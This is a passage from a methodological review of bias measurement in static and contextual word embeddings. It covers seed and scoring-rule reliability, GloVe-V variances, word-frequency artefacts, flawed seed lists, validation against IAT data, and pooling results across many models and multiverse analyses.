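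Scores from different scoring rules agreed much less than scores from different seeds, and consistency across the rules was low for most words and gender pairs. The rules' scores still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. An intraclass correlation can be low when an ordinary correlation is high, because it can also count differences in spread as disagreement. So two researchers who use different rules may rank words in much the same order but disagree about how strongly the words lean toward one gender.

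The choice of words within a list usually caused fewer problems. The eight mathematics words gave consistent results in AskScience, but in AskHistorians their consistency was low and depended heavily on the algorithm and the scoring rule. A list that works in one corpus may therefore measure something less coherent in another.

Du and colleagues also used regression to find out which words have reliable scores. These are the main coefficients, which appear to give the change in the intraclass correlation when a property rises by one standard deviation:

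| Property of the word | Agreement between seeds | Agreement between scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of its vector across seeds | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| Frequency (logarithm) | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Length of its vector | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| Similarity to its nearest neighbour | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Number of meanings (logarithm) | −0.001 | −0.001 |

The largest coefficient describes a relationship that is nearly true by definition, since a word whose vector barely changes between seeds will also have a stable bias score. Switching from the cosine rule to RIPA lowered the agreement between seeds by only 0.010. The algorithm mattered more, accounting for 18% of the variation in agreement between seeds and 43% of the variation in agreement between scoring rules, while the corpus accounted for 1% and 3%. However, the study had only two algorithms, each with its default settings. GloVe used a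 window of 15 words and skip-gram a window of 5, so part of the effect attributed to the algorithm may come from the window.

These results suggest that the random start is a minor concern for gender bias in common words. They are less reassuring for tests with personal names. *John* and *Mary* were the only names among the gender pairs, and the study did not measure racial bias, which researchers rely on much rarer names to test.

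### A variance for each GloVe vector

Estimating the uncertainty of word embeddings by retraining them is slow. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) needed about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores to train each GloVe model of their corpus, so training 100 models on resampled documents took nearly three days. Their method, GloVe-V, estimates the uncertainty of every vector from a single model.

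GloVe-V keeps the context vectors and correction terms in GloVe's formula at their fitted values. What remains for each word is an ordinary weighted regression, in which the logarithms of the word's counts are the outcomes, the context vectors are the predictors, and the numbers in the word's own vector are the coefficients. Statisticians have a standard formula for the uncertainty of regression coefficients:

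covariance of the word's vector = σ² × (sum over context words of weight × **v** **v**ᵀ)⁻¹

Here **v** is the vector of a context word, and **v** **v**ᵀ is the table of products of its entries. The error variance σ² measures how badly the model reproduces this word's counts:

σ² = weighted sum of squared errors / (number of context words − number of dimensions)

A rare word has few context words and low weights, so the sum in the first formula is small and its inverse is large, which makes the word's position uncertain. The second formula also requires the word to have more distinct context words than the model has dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, 96% of the words had enough distinct context words to compute a variance at 50 dimensions, but only 36% did at 300.

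To get an interval for a bias score, the researcher draws many random versions of each vector from its estimated distribution and recalculates the score each time. For simple scores, a formula can approximate the interval without sampling.

An ordinary file of word vectors doesn't include the co-occurrence counts, context vectors and correction terms that the method needs, so someone with only that file can't use the method unless the publisher also releases variances. Vallebueno and colleagues published vectors with variances for the most frequent words in the Corpus of Historical American English, and planned to do the same for Wikipedia with Gigaword and for a large web collection. The original GloVe program adds each word's context vector to its word vector at the end, whereas GloVe-V describes the uncertainty of the word vector alone.

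Accounting for uncertainty changed several conclusions about bias in twentieth-century American texts. The career–family test had the largest WEAT effect of three gender tests. That effect was significantly larger than the mathematics–arts effect (p < 0.001) but not the science–arts effect (p = 0.11), so the data don't show which stereotype is strongest.

Another test compared Asian and White surnames by their similarity to words that mark people as outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. The anti-Asian bias, estimated separately for each decade, had no significant trend, although an earlier study of historical embeddings had reported changes over time. A real change could have gone undetected, because a single decade contains much less text than the whole century and its scores are less precise.

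The surname test also showed that leaving out rare names, as researchers often do, can skew the measured bias. The bias was stronger for frequent Asian surnames than for the full list, probably because the frequent ones include those of historical figures such as Mao. With GloVe-V, researchers can keep the rare surnames because the interval accounts for the greater uncertainty about them.

The intervals are still too narrow for some purposes. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) argues that GloVe-V is not rigorous because it treats the context vectors as known. Vallebueno and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that GloVe-V also ignores uncertainty about the documents and the training settings. GloVe-V also treats the word lists as fixed, so the p-value below 0.001 applies only to those career and mathematics words.

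GloVe-V can give a higher or lower uncertainty for a word's embedding than resampling documents does. A word that is rare but used the same way in many documents has similar counts in every resample, so its uncertainty is low under resampling but may be high under GloVe-V. When a word is concentrated in a few documents, GloVe-V can give a low uncertainty even though the embedding changes a lot if those documents are left out. Resampling is therefore the better check on a name like *Mortimer*, since a handful of news stories could account for most of its uses.

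### Does averaging hide the noise?

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) argues that WEAT creates false confidence. WEAT averages each target word's cosines before any testing, which discards the variation among them.

The effect size depends on how many attribute words are averaged. Suppose individual cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, the figure Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found for neutral words, and the true gap between two target lists is 0.05. The effect size is about 1.1 with 8 words in each attribute list and about 1.5 with 25, because longer lists average out more of the noise. The gap is the same in both cases, so a large effect size can accompany a difference that is small compared with the spread of individual cosines.

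Their main simulation is less convincing. They drew random cosines for 16 target words and 16 attribute words, with no bias, and picked out an unusual sample with a WEAT effect of 1.27. They report that about 38% of 10,000 such samples had an effect at least as extreme. That figure can't be right for the simulation they describe. With eight independent scores in each list, an effect of 1.27 or more in either direction occurs by chance less than 1% of the time, while effects of about 0.5 or more occur in 38% of samples. The permutation test gives correct p-values here because the words it rearranges are interchangeable.

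They also checked the unusual sample with ordinary t-tests on its individual cosines. The difference between the target lists was barely significant for one attribute list (95% interval 0.005 to 0.061) and not significant for the other (−0.03 to 0.009). But WEAT combines the two differences, so testing them separately makes the evidence look weaker. In real embeddings, such t-tests would also repeat the mistake in Yadav's first analysis, because cosines that share a word are not independent.

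The proposed alternative, a hierarchical model, avoids part of this problem. It estimates an average distance for each target word and for the whole group of target words at the same time. It compares four kinds of attribute words: those stereotypically associated with the target, those associated with a different group, neutral words, and neutral descriptions of people. It gives a range that contains the true average with 89% probability, given the model and its starting assumptions.

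These intervals support more cautious conclusions than WEAT does. In the 2017 study, the flowers–insects effect was 1.50 in GloVe and 1.54 in Google News, close to the maximum of 2. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak find that the associated words are only somewhat closer than the others, and hardly closer than neutral words. For mathematics and arts, the 2017 effects were 1.06 and 0.97, but the Bayesian intervals show no systematic difference. The mathematics and arts comparison is weak, however, because it uses vectors trained on Reddit. With other word lists for religion, a group's stereotypes were no closer to it than other groups' stereotypes were in Google News, GloVe or the Reddit vectors. The same was true of race in Google News and GloVe.

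Part of the contrast arises because they compare two kinds of words by checking whether their intervals overlap, which they call a crude approximation. Two independent 89% intervals of equal width can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages has a z of 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. The hierarchical model could estimate the difference directly, which would be a fairer comparison with WEAT.

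The neutral words are a more useful addition. In the Reddit vectors, stereotypes of both genders lay at a distance of about 0.6 from gendered words, while neutral words lay at about 0.9. Words such as *nurse* and *soldier* were thus much closer to gendered words than neutral words were, but about equally close to those of either gender. A WEAT score near zero would not reveal their closeness to gendered words in general. The model still treats attribute words of the same kind as interchangeable, so a single unusual one can affect every target word. An adjustment for each attribute word would account for that, as drawing attribute words separately does in the paired bootstrap.

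## When models agree for the wrong reason

Two models can give the same bias score and both be wrong. Their agreement shows that the result is repeatable. It is valid only if the score measures what the researcher says it measures, for example how favourably people write about a group. As a rough formula,

score in one model = real association + error that all models share + error of this model alone

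Comparing models can reveal only the errors that differ between them. The errors they share can be large, because the models have so much in common. Three of the seven older English embedding files were trained on Common Crawl, and two others included Wikipedia in their training text. Researchers often test them with the same published word lists. All three algorithms learn from which words occur near each other, and nearly all bias scores use cosines. Agreement between models that differ only in their random seed is even weaker evidence of validity, since they share all their training text and the same algorithm.

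### Scores that follow word frequency

Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found a shared error of this kind in gender scores. They scored each word's association with two attribute lists, one of eight female words and one of eight male words. In a published GloVe file, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male and rarer words leaned female. In a word2vec file, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male.

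This could be a fact about English, so they tested it on text that contained no word associations. They put all the words in English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens, in random order. *Nurse* occurred as often as before, but its neighbours were random. They did this five times and averaged the scores.

In GloVe and skip-gram models trained on the shuffled text, frequent words still leaned male. The lean grew with frequency and was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram. The vectors reflect frequency as well as meaning, so frequent words probably lean male because male words are more frequent than female ones. In this corpus, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times.

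The experiment casts doubt on some of the evidence that men are the default in English. In the GloVe file that Caliskan and colleagues studied, male-leaning words made up a much larger share of the most frequent words than of the wider vocabulary. Shuffled text can produce a similar pattern, so part of it may be an artefact. The similar result from fastText doesn't rule that out, because fastText vectors also reflect word frequency.

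As an alternative, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak tested a score based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(word, list) = log [P(word and list together) / (P(word) × P(list))]

Subtracting the PMI with male words from the PMI with female words cancels the word's own frequency and leaves

gender score = log [P(word | near female words) / P(word | near male words)]

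If *nurse* makes up 0.02% of the words near female terms and 0.005% of those near male terms, the ratio is 4 and the PMI score is about 1.4. In the shuffled text, the score had no clear relation to word frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. In the real text, the average score did not lean strongly male or female in any frequency range.

PMI is noisy for rare words, and it counts only direct co-occurrence, so a researcher may need longer word lists to make up for missing synonyms. Ignoring indirect co-occurrence may matter little, because researchers who analysed the two separately found that direct co-occurrence alone could account for nearly all the biases they tested. The bigger obstacle is that PMI requires the corpus or its counts, which most people who download vectors don't have.

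### Making one word rarer

A follow-up study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), added fastText and varied the training settings. On shuffled text, cosine similarities depended on word frequency in all 78 combinations of algorithm and settings. Euclidean distance gave the same result, so the problem isn't specific to cosine.

They also altered real text. They deleted random sentences containing *he* from Wikipedia until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* stayed above 3 million. The remaining uses of *he* were a random sample of the originals, so a good measure of gender bias should hardly have moved. The scores of more than 4,000 test words changed differently in each algorithm:

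- In skip-gram, frequent words moved towards female and the others stayed about the same.
- In fastText, words of every frequency moved towards female, until all of them leaned that way.
- In GloVe, frequent words moved towards *she* and rare words towards *he*.

When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess* in GloVe, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. Scores for *african*–*european* and *rich*–*poor* were distorted similarly. When the researchers made *she* rare instead, GloVe again associated frequent words with the more frequent pronoun, but fastText behaved differently, for reasons they could not explain.

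Differences in word frequency can also look like racial bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues calculated WEAT scores from social media posts in different American metropolitan areas. Areas with higher anti-Black scores also had more racial animus by outside measures, even after the researchers adjusted for sociodemographic differences. But the frequency of Black names relative to White names explained all of these correlations. Embeddings tend to group frequent words with positive ones and rare words with negative ones. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in local posts and so look negative, whatever the posts say about Black people.

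This weakens a result that seemed dependable, the negative associations of African American first names in all seven common files. If those names are rarer than European American names in every corpus, the same error could appear in all seven files. Because the distortion depends on the algorithm, frequency might also help explain why Lauscher and Glavaš found racial bias with GloVe on three different texts but not with CBOW or fastText on Wikipedia. Testing either idea would require knowing how often each name appears in each corpus.

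### Checking a result for frequency effects

The first step is to list how often each target and attribute word occurs. Most downloaded files don't include counts, but the researcher can use a word's frequency rank instead, as Valentini and Fernandez Slezak did in their first analysis. The researcher needs separate ranks for each model, because a name can be common in tweets and rare in news.

She can then match the lists, choosing words so that the two attribute lists have similar average frequencies, and the two target lists as well. Valentini and colleagues recommend this for the attribute lists, because frequency then no longer pushes the score systematically in one direction. They warn that it is hard to balance many words at once. If matching would remove too many names, she can use a regression instead:

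association score = group + logarithm of frequency

The group term estimates the gap between Black and White names of equal frequency. This estimate is reliable only if the two groups overlap in frequency. If every Black name is rarer than every White name, the regression extrapolates from rare Black names to common ones.

A third check uses neutral words. For each name, the researcher draws a word of similar frequency that has nothing to do with either group, then calculates the gap between the two neutral lists using the same attribute words. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a gap frequency can produce by itself. Neutral words of the same type, such as place names, are better than ordinary nouns because people use them in more similar ways. This invented example shows how two models can agree when only one of them supports the claim:

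| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between White and Black names | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Average gap between neutral lists of the same frequencies | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Middle 95% of the neutral gaps | −0.015 to 0.025 | 0.020 to 0.060 |

In model B, frequency alone is enough to explain the gap. In model A it isn't.

Frequency still matters when its effect is removed from a bias score. If writers mention women or Black people less often, that is a finding in itself, but counting words measures it better than a score meant to capture how writers portray them.

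### Word lists that carry their own bias

Bias tests represent each group or concept with a list of seed words, and these lists are another source of shared error. For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier bias research. If two studies test different models with the same list, both will repeat any mistake in it.

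Some mistakes in the word lists build the conclusion into the test. One list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so it would link women to housework in any model. A widely used list of unpleasant words includes *jail*, *poverty* and *cancer*, so a group could score as unpleasant because newspapers report on its poverty, even sympathetically.

Other word lists cannot separate the groups they are meant to represent. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the axis between two lists and measured the distance between the lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but lists of Black and White surnames scored 0.05, partly because both included *Harris* and *Robinson*. Several models could all show no racial bias because these lists can't detect it.

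Antoniak and Mimno also showed how the choice of list can change a conclusion about a corpus. They trained skip-gram models on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then used six published lists of female words to measure how close words for women were to unpleasant words. The difference between the two kinds of review ranged from very small to large, depending on the list. One of the six consisted of words such as *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*, which describe stereotypes of women more than women in general. The scores also varied between lists in the Google News vectors, so a larger corpus doesn't remove the problem.

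### When *he* and *she* disagree with *man* and *woman*

Even two obvious pairs of gender words can give opposite results. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with ten base pairs, such as *she*–*he* and *mother*–*father*. On RIPA, the projection score that Du and colleagues also studied, *surgeon* leaned male with *she*–*he* but female with *woman*–*man*. With *she*–*he* and cosine similarity instead of RIPA, *surgeon* leaned male but its plural, *surgeons*, leaned female.

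With either cosines or RIPA, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten base pairs. Agreement on direction, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45 for cosines and 0.42 for RIPA. When Zhang and colleagues kept the base pair and switched between cosines and RIPA, agreement rose to 0.83. The two scores have nearly the same formula, so their agreement mostly reflects shared arithmetic and adds little support for a finding of bias.

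Geometry explains much of the disagreement between base pairs. The ten gender axes have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is very high for word vectors but corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. For a word pointing in a random direction, the chance that two such axes give it opposite signs is

60 / 180 = 1/3

Agreement in two cases out of three gives a kappa of about 0.33, not far below the observed 0.45. Many professions probably lie close to zero on these axes, so a small change of angle can reverse their lean. Reporting the lean of such words as unclear is more accurate than reporting a direction.

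Zhang and colleagues then checked the base pairs against words whose expected gender is known independently of the embeddings. They used one set of 58 trait words, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*, from a psychological inventory of gender stereotypes, and another of 26 animal words, such as *hen* and *rooster*. The table shows how well the direction of the cosine score agrees with the expected gender, measured by kappa.

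| Base pair | Stereotyped traits | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| *she*–*he* | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| *woman*–*man* | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| *mother*–*father* | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| *female*–*male* | 0.01 | 0.08 |

No pair does well on both animals and traits, and the best pair for traits is one of the weaker ones for animals. *Woman*–*man* works fairly well for animals but hardly better than chance for traits, so a pair that works for literal gender may not work for stereotypes. The study covers only one file and uses one pair at a time. Averaging several pairs should reduce the instability, but it can't correct a bias they all share.

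In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues criticize a famous piece of evidence, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". To complete an analogy, a program takes the vector for *computer programmer*, subtracts *man*, adds *woman* and looks for the nearest word. But *man* and *woman* have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the subtraction and addition almost cancel, and the answer is usually a word close to the starting point. Zhang and colleagues tried "man is to X as woman is to what?" with 550 word pairs unrelated to gender. The method returned the second word of the pair 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when that word was a plural, such as *apples* for *apple*. *Homemaker* is also close to *computer programmer* in these vectors, at 0.50. Any model that places *man* and *woman* close together will produce analogies like this, so finding them in several models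 adds little evidence.

### Leaving out one word at a time

To find out whether a result depends on a single word, the researcher removes each target and attribute word in turn, recalculates the gap in every model and puts the word back. Suppose seven of eight names have an association score of 0.02 and the eighth has 0.18. The average is 0.04, but without the eighth name it is 0.02, so one name supplies half of the result. In general, removing a word changes its list's average by

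(average − word's score) / (number of words − 1)

A bootstrap would show that this average is uncertain, and leaving out one word at a time would identify the name responsible. The researcher could then check whether that name has another meaning or belongs to a celebrity.

She should compare the most influential words across models. If dropping *Grace* halves the gap in both GloVe and fastText, the models agree largely because *Grace* is ambiguous in both. If the gap barely changes whichever word she removes, no single word is responsible for the agreement. Removing one word at a time can still miss a problem that several words share. With *Rose*, *Lily* and *Daisy* on the list, removing one leaves two names that are also flowers, so she should also remove related words together.

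### Similar scores from opposite patterns

A WEAT score can hide which group an association belongs to. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) splits the test into three levels. The first is the usual effect size. The second tests each target list separately, using SC-WEAT with each attribute word's average cosine with the whole list instead of its cosine with a single word. The third gives the four average cosines between target and attribute lists. Wolfe and colleagues applied these levels to GloVe 840B with the word lists from the 2017 study. All the tests in the table use pleasant and unpleasant words, and "n.s." marks non-significant values.

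| Target lists | WEAT | First list alone | Second list alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons | 1.53 | 1.15 | −0.59 |
| Flowers / insects | 1.50 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| European American / African American names (second test) | 1.49 | 0.35 n.s. | −0.39 n.s. |
| The same (third test) | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.63 n.s. |
| Young / old people's names | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.94 |

Weapons and old people's names are each the less pleasant list in their tests. Weapons are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, but old people's names are closer to pleasant words, only less so than young people's names. The age test's score of 1.21 therefore does not show that the text portrays old people as unpleasant.

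The scores for insects and African American names are almost identical, at 1.50 and 1.49, but they also arise in different ways. Insects have an average cosine of 0.13 with unpleasant words and 0.08 with pleasant ones. African American names are close to neither, with averages of 0.01 and 0.00. Their average cosine is at most 0.02 with every attribute list in the three racial tests. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the names are too rare in the training text to have formed clear associations, which fits the evidence on frequency.

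At the second level, a list can lean towards pleasant words merely because most words do, as on a bias axis, so neutral words are a useful comparison here too. The second level is also less sensitive than WEAT to differences between two groups. In historical embeddings, Wolfe and colleagues found that the mathematics–arts gender effect rose from 0.07 around 1960 to 1.25 in the 1990s. Neither list leaned significantly in either period, and the researchers concluded that the underlying pattern had not changed. But nonsignificant results don't show that nothing changed, and the difference between the lists may well have grown.

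The four average cosines are the most informative figures for comparing models. If two models have the same WEAT score but different averages, they don't encode the same stereotype. The averages can also reveal the uneven spread of vectors that Ono and colleagues tried to correct. If all four are high and nearly equal, small differences between them are hard to interpret.

### Comparing scores with data about people

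Data from outside the embeddings can test validity directly if they concern the same association and the same community. In 2020, researchers compared the link between men and careers in 25 languages with results from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the reaction-time test on which WEAT is modelled. About 657,000 people in 39 countries had taken its career–family version. The researchers adjusted the results for age, gender and task order, and assigned each country to its most widely spoken language.

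They first compared their gender scores for 4,671 English words with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.63 for fastText vectors trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for vectors trained on Wikipedia. They then calculated the career–family effect in each language, using translations by native speakers for nearly all of the languages.

| Outside measure | Subtitles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
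| Implicit association of men with careers | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Association people reported when asked | −0.08 n.s. | 0.34 n.s. |
| Women's share of science and technology graduates | −0.55 | −0.19 n.s. |

People whose language has a stronger career–family association also tend to have a stronger implicit association, whichever text the word vectors were trained on. This is better evidence than agreement between two models, because the implicit associations were measured from people's reaction times, not from web text. A preregistered analysis of 31 other IATs supported this link. Where British and American English differed in an association, participants from the two countries tended to differ in the same direction. This comparison needed no translation.

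The results are less precise than readers might expect from the number of participants, because the correlations are calculated across only 18 to 25 languages. The 95% interval for the Wikipedia figure of 0.48 runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The graduate figures seem to depend on the training text, but their intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be noise. The researchers also acknowledge they can't tell whether language shapes people's associations, reflects them or shares a cause with them. Countries with older populations, for example, had stronger implicit associations.

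A bias score can correlate with outside data for the wrong reason. In the regional study of Black names, WEAT scores matched outside measures of racial animus until the researchers accounted for name frequency. Anyone validating a score should therefore include word frequency and corpus size in the analysis as competing explanations. The choice of outside data also rests on assumptions, such as that conservative news outlets would use more biased language than liberal ones.

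### Predicting what a system will do

Engineers need a different kind of validation, one that tests whether a biased embedding leads to a biased product. An earlier study had found that WEAT scores usually don't predict this. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the word lists were mismatched. For instance, the earlier study had compared a WEAT score for mathematics and arts with a system's errors about occupations.

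Katô and Miyao tested systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. The test swaps the pronoun's gender and measures how much worse the system does. They made 45 versions of the embeddings, with a range of biases, either by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving selected vectors closer together or further apart.

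WEAT scores calculated with the occupations and pronouns from the test itself correlated with the systems' bias at 0.83 to 0.91, in both skip-gram and fastText. With three of the standard WEAT gender tests, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11. A score for one stereotype is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both concern gender.

Matching the lists didn't help with systems that detect hate speech. Correlations with performance gaps between tweets about men and women, or between White-sounding and African American-sounding tweets, ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun test depends on links between individual words, as WEAT does, whereas a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech.

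The high correlations also come from embeddings that the researchers deliberately made more or less biased, using expanded versions of the same word lists. Ordinary downloaded embeddings differ less on any one stereotype and more in other ways, so WEAT may rank them less accurately. A WEAT score of 0 also doesn't mean that a system is fair, since embeddings with that score still produced a performance difference of around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

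### The case against embedding-based measures

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) surveys bias measures for contextual models such as BERT. It advises against using them to judge systems and recommends testing finished applications instead, mainly because the measures' results depend on choices that should not matter. To get a vector from a contextual model, a researcher usually places the word in a supposedly neutral sentence. Bias scores from "There is the …" and "The … is there" correlated at −0.07 when the vector represented the whole sentence, and at 0.47 when it represented only the word.

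They also argue that the harm occurs in the application, for example when a system matches people with jobs. Training a model for a particular task can add biases that the original vectors did not contain. A company could also present a low bias score as proof that its system is fair, although such scores can at most indicate that bias is present.

The evidence that embedding measures fail to predict behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they are unstable. Delobelle and colleagues compared five bias measures with the performance gap between men and women in systems that guess a person's profession from a biography. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.80 in absolute value. But the study used only five language models, and with a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper's conclusion is also milder than its headline advice,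 since it allows one embedding-based measure in a mix of measures.

The objection about choosing sentences doesn't apply to static embeddings, which give each word a single vector, but the objections about word lists and about harm in the application still do. A company that wants to know whether its system treats people equally should therefore test the system itself, and can use WEAT to look for the source of any problem it finds. A social scientist studying a corpus usually has no such system to test. The closest equivalent is data about the people who wrote or read the text, such as surveys, reaction times or ratings of the same words.

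## Combining and reporting results from several models

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used 35 pretrained models to study whether English text portrays artificial intelligence (AI) as competent and as warm, the two dimensions many psychologists use to describe stereotypes. Their results show the benefits of using many models and how easily the combined figures can mislead.

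Five of the models were static, three from GloVe and two from fastText. For these, Wang and colleagues used SC-WEAT to compare how close words such as *robot* are to words for high and low competence, and to words for high and low warmth. The other 30 were BERT and related models. For these, the researchers used the Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT), which compares how probable a term like *artificial intelligence* is in the blank of paired sentences such as "The … is warm" and "The … is cold."

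The table gives the regression coefficients in standard deviations of the scores, with standard errors in brackets. A positive coefficient means AI leans towards competence or warmth. The dictionaries of trait words are named after their compilers.

| Method | Dictionary | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-WEAT, 5 static models | Kurdi | 0.612 (0.041) | 0.093 (0.038) |
| SC-WEAT, 5 static models | Nicolas | 0.293 (0.005) | 0.160 (0.004) |
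| FMAT, 30 BERT-type models | Kurdi | 0.311 (0.007) | −0.279 (0.007) |
| FMAT, 30 BERT-type models | Bao and Gries | 0.097 (0.005) | −0.098 (0.005) |

The competence coefficient for AI is positive in every model, although the largest is six times the smallest. The warmth coefficient is positive in the static models and negative in the others. Wang and colleagues pooled the results in a meta-analysis and found coefficients of 0.326 for competence and −0.032 for warmth, but the warmth coefficient was not significant.

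The pooled warmth figure describes neither kind of model. It is near zero because the two kinds show clear but opposite associations that cancel out, though an average near zero could also mean that neither shows any association. Wang and colleagues report the disagreement and suggest that the perceived warmth of AI depends on context. The disagreement could also come from the method, since one kind of model is measured by the similarity between word vectors and the other by the probability of a word in a sentence. In a separate experiment, people associated AI with high warmth, as the static models do. But the participants were native Chinese speakers, so their responses can't establish what associations English text contains.

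The pooled estimates are almost exactly the plain averages of the four coefficients, 0.328 and −0.031, so the meta-analysis probably had only four inputs. Its 95% interval for competence runs from 0.120 to 0.531. With so few inputs, an interval based on the *t* distribution is safer and would run from about −0.01 to 0.66. All four rows still support the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain.

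### Five models are not five independent samples

The standard errors in the table also look too small. When a regression compares two equal groups of scores with a standard deviation of 1,

standard error ≈ 2 / √(number of scores)

A standard error of 0.041 therefore implies roughly 2,000 scores, and one of 0.005 implies more than 150,000. If each AI word had one average score per model for high competence and one for low, even 50 AI words would give only 500 scores and a standard error of 0.09. The regressions probably used a separate score for every combination of AI word, trait word and model. For example, 20 AI words, 22 trait words and five models would give 2,200 scores.

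Those rows overlap, like the pairs of biographies in Yadav's first analysis, so an unusual vector for *robot* affects every row that contains the word. Wang and colleagues describe plain linear regressions and mention no adjustment for repeated words or models. An adjustment could change the warmth result with the Kurdi dictionary, which would lose significance if the true standard error were a quarter larger. The competence result with the same dictionary would stay significant even if the standard error were more than seven times as large.

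The same problem arises when a researcher treats the models themselves as independent. If the errors of *m* models all correlate at *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent models:

| Correlation between the models' errors | 5 models are worth | 30 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

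Adding models never gives a researcher more information than 1/*r* independent models would, where *r* is the correlation between the models' results. This correlation is rarely low in practice because pretrained models have so much in common.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent. Lin advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis beforehand and to report the number of clusters (groups of related observations) in the data. The usual correction for clustering is unreliable with only a few clusters, so Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead.

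With five embeddings, the simplest solution is to report the numerical estimate from each one. Wang and colleagues show the results for individual embeddings only in a chart, so readers can't easily check whether GloVe and fastText agree about warmth. If an average is useful, a paired bootstrap can give it an interval that reflects the choice of words, but that interval doesn't generalize to all English text.

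A joint regression that tests for differences between models has to pair the scores of the same word. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that when language models answer the same questions, a baseline for each question makes the comparison between models more precise, while a baseline for each category of question does little. In an embedding study, the regression therefore needs a baseline for every name, not just for every list of names. If the standard error of the difference is about as large as it would be if the models' scores came from unrelated words, the regression probably lacks these per-name baselines.

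### A small multiverse analysis

The choice of model is one of several that can change a result. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of these choices and reports all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the choices, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the rest.

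They applied the method to three published studies in computational social science. A finding about news coverage of China kept its direction in all the combinations that produced a result. The second study had found that children befriend classmates who are about as helpful as they are, but only 47 of 324 combinations gave a clear effect in that direction, and most of those 47 measured similarity as the original study had. The third study inferred politicians' personality traits from their language, and its results varied with the algorithm used to classify sentences. Some algorithms also failed to classify many sentences, and the failures were unevenly spread across political parties. Missing names can distort an embedding study in the same way, so researchers should record them for every combination in a multiverse.

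Suppose a researcher wants to test whether women's first names lie closer to family words than men's do in English text. A manageable multiverse could look like this:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | GloVe 840B, GloVe 2024 Wiki-Giga, fastText Crawl, fastText Wiki-News, word2vec Google News |
| Names | Two published lists, cleaned by the same rules |
| Measure | Cosines, or ranks of the cosines within each model |
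| Frequency control | Lists matched for frequency, or a regression that includes frequency |

The analysis produces 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 results. To put them on one scale, the researcher divides each gap between women's and men's names by the standard deviation of all the names' scores. Four of the models are versions of GloVe and fastText, with each algorithm trained once on web text and once on text mainly from Wikipedia and news. The researcher can use these four to compare the influence of algorithm and text, although differences in letter case and preparation remain.

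The measures exclude projection onto a bias axis because it ranks the names exactly as the association score does when both use vectors of length 1. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* recommends removing such redundant options, which would double the number of results without testing anything new.

### Plotting the results and finding the choice that matters

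The usual plot is a specification curve. The researcher sorts the 40 results from smallest to largest and draws each as a dot with its interval. Below the dots, a grid marks which model, list, measure and frequency control produced each result. If the marks for GloVe cluster at one end, its results are systematically larger or smaller than those of the other models.

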